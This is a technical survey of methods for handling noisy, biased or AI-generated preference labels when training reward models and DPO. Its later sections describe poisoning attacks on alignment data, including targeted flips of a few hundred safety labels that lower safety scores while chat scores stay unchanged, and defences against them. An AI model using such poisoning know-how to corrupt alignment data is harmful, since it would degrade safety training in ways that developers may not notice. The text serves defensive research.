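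A simplified linear regression problem illustrates why a few trusted examples can be more useful for selecting training data than for training the model directly. Half of the training labels are correct, and the other half contain a systematic error linked to an irrelevant feature. Training on all the data makes the model rely on that feature, and a handful of trusted examples cannot fully correct the model afterwards. But if the developer can search all subsets of the training data and keep the one whose model does best on the trusted examples, the error disappears as the training data grow. Four trusted examples are enough for this proof because the candidate models differ in only two coefficients that matter. A reward model can go wrong in far more ways and presumably needs far more trusted pairs.

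### DORM: one weight for each dataset

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, also solve the two-level problem, but learn only five weights, one for each of five datasets. They start from a rough estimate of quality. For each pair, they run the reward model several times with parts of it randomly disabled. This gives the uncertainty u (how much the predictions vary) and the disagreement q (how far the average prediction is from the label). The starting weight is

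w⁰ = exp(u − γq)

where γ sets the penalty for disagreement. Uncertain pairs gain weight because the model has more to learn from them, while confident contradictions lose weight. The outer problem then adds a penalty β(w − w⁰)² for moving away from these estimates. A second copy of the model replaces the costly second derivatives, so an epoch takes 3.5 hours instead of 2.4.

With 50,000 training examples and 3,500 trusted ones, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with the two-level method and starting weights scored 90.2% on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. The model scored 85.3% with ordinary training on all of these data, 86.4% with the starting weights alone, and 89.1% with the two-level method but no starting weights. Part of the gain comes from using the trusted set for more than weighting. In the published algorithm, each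 update of the reward model also includes the gradient of the trusted-set loss, and the same set determines how the model's 12 separate scores combine into one.

More trusted data helped at both training sizes:

| Trusted examples | 50,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| 5,000 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 10,000 | 91.5 | 92.1 |

Adding 6,500 trusted examples raised the score as much as adding 50,000 training examples. But the smaller set is "trusted" only in a weak sense, because the sizes listed in the paper imply that equal numbers of its examples came from each of the five datasets, including two whose weights DORM later reduced to 0.06 and 0.07.

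In a test with a smaller model, Zhang and colleagues flipped 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels at random. DORM's score fell from 69.5% to 65.6%, while ordinary training's fell from 66.8% to 62.0%. DORM's lead grew only from 2.7 to 3.6 points, so most of it was present without added noise, as with several of the noise-robust losses. This is expected if the weights apply to whole datasets, because random flips make all the datasets about equally worse.

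### Trusted models as the reference

Instead of using trusted labels to learn weights, a developer can use trusted reward models to check each label. This requires no metagradients, and it makes it possible to reverse a label, which a nonnegative weight cannot do. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, assembled a committee of eight highly ranked reward models and had them judge HH-RLHF:

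| Models that agree with the human label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues then asked three people to review 40 pairs from each group. Of the labels that no model agreed with and the reviewers also rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. In the harmlessness data, both responses were often bad in pairs with little agreement. The researchers therefore flipped the labels that no model supported, deleted the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes, and kept everything else, including pairs on which people seemed to disagree because of taste.

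GPT-4o judged that a model trained with DPO on the cleaned data beat or tied one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data also predicted 83% of test preferences correctly, compared with 72% for the other model. However, each model was apparently tested on its own version of the test set, cleaned or original, and cleaning makes a test set easier to predict.

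Members of a committee can make the same mistakes, as AI judges can. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. A committee drawn from that list would provide far fewer independent judgments than it has members. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests. This weakens the case for choosing a committee by RewardBench score and for relying on DORM's main result.

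The Skywork team built its own reference instead. It collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and processed them in two stages. In the first, which covered up to a million pairs, people verified some labels using search engines, language models and code execution. AI judges labelled other pairs after seeing similar verified examples. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human-verified ones, and sent more pairs similar to those it had misjudged for labelling.

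In the second stage, the team trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% over seven tests, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%, so many of the discarded labels were apparently wrong.

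In a smaller experiment on the first round, filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone raised it by 0.1. In another comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure, with its guidelines and outside tools, added 3.2. Careful checking seems to matter more than having a person supply the label. The AI judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might narrow the gap with people.

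### Quality as the trusted set defines it

All these methods favour whatever the trusted set favours, including features that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the one-step formula is applied to a reward model that scores responses only on correctness and length, and all its margins are still zero. In the trusted set, the preferred responses are on average 1 unit more correct and half a unit longer than the rejected ones. In the question about boiling water, the right answer is 1 unit more correct but 3 units shorter. The dot product that determines the pair's weight is 1 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the pair loses weight when it is labelled correctly and would gain weight if the label were flipped. If the preferred and rejected responses in the trusted set had the same average length, the dot product would be 1 and the correctly labelled pair would gain weight.

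Random label flips in the trusted set are less dangerous than a consistent bias. They only weaken the signal used to learn the weights, and a larger set can compensate for that, but adding more pairs with the same bias does not remove the bias.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this dependence deliberately in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They flipped 6.6% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer responses. To find these flips, they computed influence on a trusted set of 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also the concise one. To find flips that favoured flattery, they used a trusted set of 171 pairs with helpful, objective answers. In both cases, influence functions were better at finding the flips than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection. People also reviewed 100 pairs that the method had flagged in the original data and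 judged 47 mislabelled. The other 53 conflicted with the trusted set but were not clear mistakes, so deleting all 100 would have removed more acceptable labels than bad ones.

A trusted set can also be too small for the number of weights. When Driss and colleagues fitted 155,577 separate weights to the 3,000 Expert pairs, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones improved only the loss on the trusted pairs. They used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. With the larger STEM set, the test loss kept falling almost throughout. Learning a formula that computes weights from the text, or one weight per dataset, should reduce the risk of overfitting, but then the method can no longer single out individual bad labels.

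Testing on held-out pairs from the same source can reveal this kind of overfitting, but not a bias in the trusted set, because the test pairs share that bias. Driss and colleagues tested each weighted model on the domain it targeted, so a model tuned to STEM may have become worse at judging poetry or everyday advice without the test showing it. Their Expert set is also "trusted" only in a loose sense, because Arena selected its comparisons for their sophisticated prompts, and the labels are still votes by the site's users.

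## Combining human labels with AI labels

Because AI labels are cheap, developers often have a few thousand human labels and many times that number from an AI judge. Driss and colleagues showed, using Arena votes and Gemini's labels, that learned weights can identify the useful part of such a mixture. A more direct approach is to have the judge label the same pairs that people labeled, measure how its labels differ from theirs, and correct for the difference.

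### Errors that repeat

An AI judge's biases, unlike a hurried annotator's random errors, do not cancel out as the number of labels grows. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that Zheng and colleagues documented in 2023: judges favour longer answers, the answer shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves.

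Position bias is the easiest to handle. If the order of the responses is random, an AI judge's preference for the first one is unrelated to quality and acts like ordinary noise. Shuffling cannot remove a preference for length, because reordering the responses doesn't change how long they are. A judge's preference for models similar to itself does harm when the two responses come from different models, since the trained model then learns one model family's style as if it were quality. Adding more judges doesn't help if they share these biases.

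### The best fixed weight

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more detailed of two answers. There are n = 1,000 human labels and N = 100,000 AI labels on other pairs. A single label has a standard deviation of s = 0.5, and the judge's rate is B = 0.05 too high. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (AI average) + (1 − w) × (human average)

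The AI average has a squared bias of B² and a variance of s²/N, while the human average has only a variance of s²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

w² (B² + s²/N) + (1 − w)² s²/n

and it is smallest at

w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + s²/N + B²)

With these numbers, w = 0.00025 / (0.00025 + 0.0000025 + 0.0025) = 9%. The table covers different values of the bias. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. For the human labels alone, it is 1.58 percentage points.

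| AI bias B | Best weight on the AI average | Typical error, points | Human labels that 100,000 AI labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.16 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 71% | 0.85 | 2,440 |
| 0.02 | 38% | 1.24 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 1.51 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 2% | 1.56 | 25 |

At a bias of 0.05, even an unlimited number of AI labels would be worth only s²/B² = 100 human labels. Weighting all labels equally would give the AI average 99% of the weight, and the combined estimate would have an error of about 5 points, three times the error of the human labels alone.

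The same arithmetic applies to training, because each training step follows an average over pairs. But in training, the judge has a different bias for each feature of the responses, and the developer doesn't know these biases in advance.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

If the judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people labelled, the developer can estimate its bias and remove it:

estimate = AI average on the large set + (human average − AI average) on the shared set

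The result is unbiased no matter how large the judge's bias is, as long as the shared pairs are a random sample of the same population. The error now depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree on individual pairs. If they disagree on a share d of pairs, the variance is s²/N + (d − B²)/n. With B = 0.05, the typical error is 1.41 points at 20% disagreement and 1.00 at 10%, both below the 1.51 from the best fixed weight.

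But when disagreement exceeds 25%, this correction is worse than ignoring the AI labels. Gemini disagreed with 32% of the Arena votes, and at that rate the typical error would be 1.79 points. The remedy is to scale the correction by a factor λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the shared set)

The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ because the bracketed term is zero on average. If c is the correlation between human and AI labels on the same pair, the best λ is close to c, and the variance falls to about (1 − c²) s²/n. At 32% disagreement, c is about 0.36, so 1,000 human labels combined with AI labels give about the same precision as 1,150 human labels alone. For the combination to match 2,000 human labels, the AI judge would have to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs.

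This method is called prediction-powered inference, and developers mostly use it to evaluate systems. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined human judgments on 30 search queries with a language model's judgments on 60,000. The standard error of the measured search quality fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what human judgments alone would give with 49 queries. Using only 3,000 AI-judged queries gave nearly the same result, as expected from the formula.

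Choosing λ also takes data. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Mani and colleagues that the scaled correction can do worse than the human labels alone if the AI labels correlate too weakly with them.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the full correction (λ = 1) to the DPO loss:

loss = average AI-label loss on the large set − average of k × (AI-label loss − human-label loss) on the shared set

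The factor k adjusts for human-labelled pairs that come from a different model than the AI-labelled pairs. It is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled pairs would write both responses, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled pairs would.

Let m be the margin in favour of the response that the person chose. The two losses in the bracket cancel when the judge agrees with the person and differ by m when it disagrees, as in the derivation of rDPO. The correction therefore adds −km/n to the loss for each disagreement and nothing for the other shared pairs. On pairs with random flips, the correction on average removes the term εm that the flips add. rDPO removes the same term but needs the developer to supply ε, whereas debiased DPO measures it.

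Each disagreement pushes the model towards the person's choice with a constant force of k/n, while an AI label's force is never more than 1/N. With 1,000 human labels, 100,000 AI labels and k = 1, one disagreement counts at least as much as 100 AI labels, so a single human mistake can do a lot of damage. Because the force stays constant as the margin grows, the loss has no lower limit, as with rDPO, and the theory again depends on the assumption that rewards are bounded.

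The theory also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that k stays within fixed limits. The second assumption is hard to meet for long texts. If one model gives every token a probability 1% higher than the other does, k is about 50 for two responses of 200 tokens each. Under these assumptions, the bound on the lost reward has one term that shrinks as 1/√N and another that shrinks as √(ν/n), where ν is the disagreement rate. At 10% disagreement, 1,000 human labels count as 10,000 in the second term. A final term covers errors in estimating k.

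In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in three datasets to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. Another test used real model errors, with the small language model Qwen3-1.7B supplying the AI labels and the larger Qwen3-30B standing in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates, at the lower sampling temperature where two were tested. The last column shows how far debiased DPO closed the gap between ordinary DPO and DPO on fully correct labels, as a share of that gap.

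| Task and source of errors | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92% |
| Dialogue, small model's errors | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60% |

The correction recovered less when the errors came from a real model, Qwen3-30B. The same model judged the final answers in that test, so imitating it would raise the score. The pairs with correct labels were a random part of the same pool, so k should have been 1 throughout, and the experiments don't test that adjustment.

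The comparison lacks an important baseline, plain DPO on the human labels alone, which might have done about as well. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, when 40% of labels are flipped, each carries only 4% as much information as a clean one. The AI labels, which cover 80% of the pairs, would then carry about as much information as correct labels on 3% of the dataset, compared with 20% for the human labels.

### Debiased identity preference optimization

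Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from the original goal of identity preference optimization (IPO), which is to maximise how often the trained model's responses beat those of the reference model, minus a penalty for moving away from it. During training, both models write new responses and the AI judge compares them. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias:

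win rate = average AI verdict on new pairs − average of ½ (AI label − human label)(k₁ − k₂) on the shared pairs

A label is 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The factor k₁ is the probability that the trained model writes the first response and the reference model writes the second, divided by the probability that the model that produced the human-labelled pairs writes both. The factor k₂ is the same ratio with the responses swapped. In practice, DIPO clips both factors.

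The bound on DIPO's loss multiplies the judge's error by the error in estimating the model behind the human-labelled pairs, so the judge's bias drops out if that model is known exactly. Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO's win-rate estimate has the lowest possible variance when AI labels are plentiful. This proof assumes that the judge's preference probabilities converge to the human ones, so it doesn't cover a judge with a lasting bias.

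DIPO's results are weaker than those for debiased DPO. On summaries with randomly flipped labels, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons at low temperature, against 66.2% for uncorrected IPO and 85.3% for IPO with fully correct labels. An older offline version of IPO, with no bias correction, reached 73.1%. Adding a term for the human labels raised DIPO to 77.6%. A further test used real model errors, and Qwen3-30B, which had stood in for human labelers in the DPO test, served as the unreliable AI judge.

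### ABC-Align: accepting some bias

A fixed weight works well when the judge's bias is small, and a correction works well when it is large. ABC-Align (for "adaptive bias control") covers both cases by mixing three gradients, which are the directions in which different labels would move the model:

gradient = a × (human labels) + b × (AI labels on the large set) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels on the shared pairs)

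Setting a = 1 and b = 0 uses only the human labels, and a = 0 with b = 1 uses only the AI labels on the large set. With a = 1 and b = λ, the formula is the scaled correction. The bias of the mixture is (1 − a)B, so b affects only the variance. For a very large N, Frankel and colleagues derive the best values:

a = B² / (B² + S/n), with S = σ² − C²/σ_f²
b = (1 − a) + a C/σ_f²

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single human label, σ_f² is the variance of the gradient from a single AI label, C is the covariance of the two gradients on the same pair, and B is now the length of the bias vector. If human and AI labels are uncorrelated, C is zero and 1 − a is the best fixed weight from the first example. Every unbiased method has a = 1 and a variance of at least S/n, however many AI labels there are.

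The next table applies the methods to the example with 1,000 human and 100,000 AI labels, for a judge that disagrees with people on 20% of pairs. It shows how many human labels alone would match each method's accuracy if the developer knew all the quantities in the formulas.

| Method | B = 0.01 | B = 0.05 | B = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 3,440 | 1,100 | 1,020 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 1,240 | 1,250 | 1,300 |
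| Scaled correction (best λ) | 1,550 | 1,570 | 1,610 |
| Best a and b | 3,950 | 1,670 | 1,640 |

Choosing both coefficients helps most when the bias is small. At B = 0.05 it is only slightly better than the scaled correction.

In real training these quantities are unknown and keep changing, so ABC-Align adjusts a and b after every step to reduce an estimate of the gradient's error. The method estimates the overlap between the AI bias and the true gradient by comparing two halves of the human-labelled batch, and subtracts it. This correction is needed because a bias that points against the true gradient shortens the mixed gradient, which would otherwise look like a reduction in noise. The gap between the method's average error and that of the best fixed a and b then shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps.

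ABC-Align applies one pair of coefficients to all of the model's parameters, so a judge that is biased about length but reliable about facts gets the same weight on both.

### What ABC-Align gained

In a synthetic test with 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels, ABC-Align nearly matched training on AI labels alone when the simulated judge was accurate, and relied more on the human labels as the judge became more biased. Frankel and colleagues then trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork preference data. When 1% of the pairs kept their original labels and 20% of the other labels were flipped at random, the model trained with ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly. PP-SSL, an earlier method that keeps a = 1 and tunes only b, reached 70%, and training on the original labels alone reached 64%.

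A more realistic test used other reward models as judges, with original labels for 5% of the pairs:

| AI judge | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

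In the last row, ABC-Align gained five points from an untrained scorer's labels, which carry no information about human preferences. In theory, it should have fallen back to the scaled correction, as in PP-SSL. Mixing in random labels may reduce overfitting in the same way as label smoothing, which may also explain some of the gain in the other rows. ABC-Align also did better with the Qwen judge than with the more accurate Llama judge.

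A separate experiment compared fixed settings of a and b, with original labels for 5% of pairs and 10% of the remaining labels flipped. The best setting, near a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, gave 69%. The best setting with a = 1 gave 67%, which supports accepting some bias. Both figures are well below the 77% from the harder condition of the main test, so the two experiments are probably not comparable.

Frankel and colleagues used DPO to train all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's ratings as the "human" labels and 10% of the labels outside the trusted part flipped. With 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. With 30% trusted labels, training on those alone gave 68%. This is higher than pooling in the 5% case, although by the (1 − 2ε)²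 rule the pooled data were equivalent to about 39,000 clean labels, over twice the 18,000 trusted labels in the 30% case. The number of usable labels therefore cannot explain the ranking, and the baselines may have been poorly tuned.

The last experiment trained a model on school mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Checks of the final answer replaced human labels on some of the questions, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. Because the model's answers change throughout training, the method recalculated a and b from each batch using the formulas above. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of test problems with 5% of questions checked and 75.2% with 30% checked, about 1.5 to 2 points more than PP-SSL.

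### Weighting AI labels by confidence

The corrections use human labels to measure the judge's errors. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use them to train the judge instead. They fine-tune a small language model on about 30% of the human labels and let it label the remaining pairs for a larger model. Their method, CW-PO, multiplies the loss on each pair by the small model's confidence:

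weight = 2σ(d) − 1

where d is the difference between its scores for the two responses. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. If p is the probability that the small model assigns to its own label, the weight is 2p − 1. At a margin of zero, the pull is then p − ½, the same as for a soft label of p. The two differ later, because a soft label stops raising the margin at d and the confidence weight does not.

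On HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter judge, weighted by confidence, scored 75.2%. It scored 72.0% without the weights and 71.1% with human labels on the same pairs. Training on all the human labels, including those used for the judge, gave 72.7%. With another model family, training on all the human labels did better than training on the weighted judge labels (71.9% against 69.9%). Averaged over several datasets and both families, weighting scored 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the 30% most confident pairs.

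These results are surprising because the small judges' labels matched the human labels on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. The scores show how often a reward model rated the trained model's answer above that of the model before preference training. That starting model had been fine-tuned on the responses that either people or the small judge preferred, so the methods were apparently compared against different starting models. In a direct comparison, the reward model still rated CW-PO's answers above those of the model trained on human labels more than half the time, but no people rated the answers.

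Confidence is a poor guide when the judge has learned the wrong thing. Afzali and colleagues trained the small judge on helpfulness data mixed with harmful examples whose labels an attacker had deliberately reversed. They then measured the larger model's performance on harmlessness prompts:

| Share of poisoned labels | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence weights | 69.3 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
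| Without weights | 70.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 62.2 |

The weights reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. A judge that has learned a consistent false rule can apply it with high confidence, and no human labels remain to reveal the error.

The method also failed when the larger model wrote new responses during training, which the small judge had not learned to assess. On HH-RLHF it scored 55.1% in this setting, slightly below the 56.3% the small judge achieved without the confidence weights. Using a separate reward model as the judge gave 85.3%.

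### Which pairs people should label

A developer can send each pair to whichever kind of annotator suits it, instead of correcting AI labels afterwards. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Miranda and colleagues that divides pairs between people and AI judges to make the best use of a fixed budget for human annotation.

Routing difficult pairs to people corrects more errors per human label, but it can make the remaining AI errors harder to measure. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of difficult pairs, which make up a quarter of the data, and on 5% of the rest. People who label only difficult pairs will correct about 30 errors per 100 labels, compared with about 11 if they label pairs at random. But the 30% error rate on difficult pairs is far above the judge's overall rate of about 11%. To use both routing and a correction, a developer also needs human labels for a random sample of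 the easy pairs, and has to account for the different sampling rates.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study the same problem for the pairs that the judge labels. A judge's errors may cancel out over a whole dataset but not over the pairs a developer selects, so calibrating the judge beforehand is not enough. They therefore estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together:

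log-odds that people choose A = reward difference
log-odds that the judge chooses A = reward difference + judge's deviation

If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, the labels can't show whether the judge is responding to accuracy or length. In a simple case with one quality feature and one bias feature, a correlation of 0.9 between them leaves only 1 − 0.81 = 19% of the judge's information about quality. The proposed design, NAOD, selects pairs in which the two features vary separately, and prioritises features that would change the trained model's behaviour.

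Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 Arena comparisons with 17 AI judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels at a time. Compared with a design that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs, NAOD cut the error in the resulting model's behaviour by 29%, measured against a reward fitted to other human votes. But the reward model predicted human choices about as accurately with NAOD (58.27%) as with the other design (58.21%) or random selection (58.22%). NAOD also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels to learn what the judges' biases look like. In simulations with too little of this earlier data, it did worse than the design that ignored bias.

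### When the human labels are biased

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but human annotators are biased too, for example toward longer answers. If people and the judge overrate long answers equally, the measured bias is zero and the correction changes nothing. If only people overrate them, the correction makes the AI labels worse. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 50% of pairs, the judge picks it in 50% and people pick it in 55%. The correction then raises the judge's rate from an accurate 50% to 55%. ABC-Align would likewise measure a bias of 0.05 and rely mostly on the human labels.

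Afzali and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which the small judge seems to be right. A user asks which foods curb the appetite. The human label marks a reply about drinking water and exercising as better, while the judge assigns a probability close to 1 that the reply listing foods is better.

Whether a bias in human labels matters depends on what the labels are for. If a developer wants to know what a group of users likes, that group's choices are the right standard, even when they reflect a taste for long answers. For questions of fact or safety, the developer needs checked answers.

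Careful checking matters most on the pairs labeled by both a person and the AI judge, because each disagreement there can outweigh a hundred AI labels. A developer should check the pairs on which the two disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements would correct human slips that contradict the judge but miss those that match its errors, so the judge would look more accurate than it is.

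## Bots, attackers and data of unknown origin

Careless annotators make errors across whatever pairs they label, but an attacker can choose which labels to corrupt. If an attacker reverses 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the overall noise rate is only 1%. Random flips at that rate would affect about 12 pairs in a topic with 1,200, but an attacker who puts all 1,000 in that topic reverses 83% of its labels.

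If the topic is treated as a single clear question with 200 correct labels and 1,000 wrong ones, the plain loss settles at a margin of log(200/1,000) = −1.61 for the correct answer. rDPO makes this worse. The margin settles at −1.66 with the noise rate set to the dataset's true 1% and at −2.40 with it set to 10%, and at 20% it falls without limit. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO also follow the majority, and methods that judge labels by the model's own scores would flag the 200 correct ones. A model that follows the majority on this topic therefore learns the attacker's preference, unless its knowledge from other topics is strong enough to outweigh these labels.

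### A few hundred well-chosen flips

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, measured how much the choice of pairs matters. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can often interpret. With GPT-4o's help they picked out 32 features related to safety. Each pair's score shows how much more strongly the preferred response expresses the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than the rejected response does. They then flipped the labels that taught safety most strongly. These are the RewardBench scores of the 1-billion-parameter model:

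| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 deliberately selected preference labels lowered the safety score by 9 points, while flipping 5,000 at random had no visible effect on it. The selected flips barely changed the chat score, so a developer who tested only general quality would not have noticed them.

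The same scores can help to clean data. When Shi and colleagues deleted the 4% of original pairs with the lowest scores, safety rose to 94.2, compared with 93.0 after deleting 4% at random. The gain is small, since randomly flipping 0.5% of labels also raised safety by 0.9 points, presumably by chance. The method might work better against an attack. Reversing a label reverses the sign of its score, so the most damaging flips should have the lowest scores and be deleted. But Shi and colleagues cleaned only the original data, and a developer under attack would have to compute the scores with a model trained on the poisoned labels.

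### Limiting what any flip can do

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage that any set of K flipped labels could do, without trying to identify the flipped pairs. Their proofs cover log-linear models, in which each response has a fixed list of features and training only adjusts the weight on each feature.

Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. With the correct label, the pair's gradient is −βσ(−m)v. With the label flipped, it is βσ(m)v. Because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the difference is always βv, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of this shift,

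s = β × length of v

is therefore available before training starts, and it is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label. Pairs with very different responses have a high s.

The first version of the defence, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest s. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them the weight

w = exp(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ)

where the pair with the largest s has rank 1. With the main experiment's settings, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weight rises from 0.09 for the top pair to almost 1 at rank 48,000.

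For Trim-K, the theorem compares the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data with the gradient on the full clean data. If the attacker flips at most K of the N labels, the two differ by at most

bias from deleting clean pairs + Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the largest s among the pairs that remain. The bias is at most Kδ plus the sum of the K largest values of s, all divided by N. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the trained parameters can move, at any point in training. The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the true number of flips, and it requires that training stay within a bounded region.

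The theorem also doesn't establish that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can shift the DPO gradient by at most the sum of the K largest values of s, divided by N. The explicit bound for trimming contains that same sum plus two more terms, so it is always larger. If every pair has s = 1 and K is 30% of the data, the bound is 0.30 for plain DPO and 1.03 for Trim-K. Trimming may still help, because the actual bias from deleting pairs can be much smaller than its formula allows. Yang and colleagues note that their bounds don't rank the methods.

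### How the defence performed

The main experiment flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from SHP in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest s, or in a pattern chosen to steer the model towards a policy the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues call 30% a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained by plain DPO on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better, and "penalty" means a term added to the loss to discourage moving away from the reference model.

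| Method | No flips | Random | Largest s | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

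rDPO, which received the true noise rate, was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Its correction divides by 1 − 2ε, so at a noise rate of 30% each flip shifts its gradient 2.5 times as far as it shifts DPO's. With random flips the extra force cancels on average. With chosen flips it works for the attacker. Dr. DPO favours labels that the model already fits, and once the model has started to follow the attacker, those are the attacker's labels.

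Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes, but against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence. It deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, which left a noise rate of 25% in the remaining data, and it also deleted almost 28,000 honest pairs that had a strong influence on training. Adding the penalty made Trim-K better than no defence, but the penalty without any trimming accounts for 93% of the improvement over plain DPO. WDPO, an older method designed for changes in the user population, came closest to the clean model here. Its distance from the clean model hardly depends on the attack, probably because it too penalises movement away from the reference model, but this stability comes with worse results when the data are clean.

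When the attack was smaller, with 5% of labels flipped in the targeted way on three datasets, every version with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than plain DPO did. Setting K too high also moves the model away from the clean one. When no labels were flipped but K was still 48,000, Trim-K ended at a distance of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. In the example with 1,000 bad pairs, setting K = 1,000 would delete the pairs whose responses differ most across the whole dataset, and few of those may come from the attacked topic.

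The theory doesn't extend to a full language model, in which the features change during training and the effect of a flip changes with them. In a preliminary test with a tiny nonlinear network, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.141, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.115.

### Poisoned pairs with correct labels

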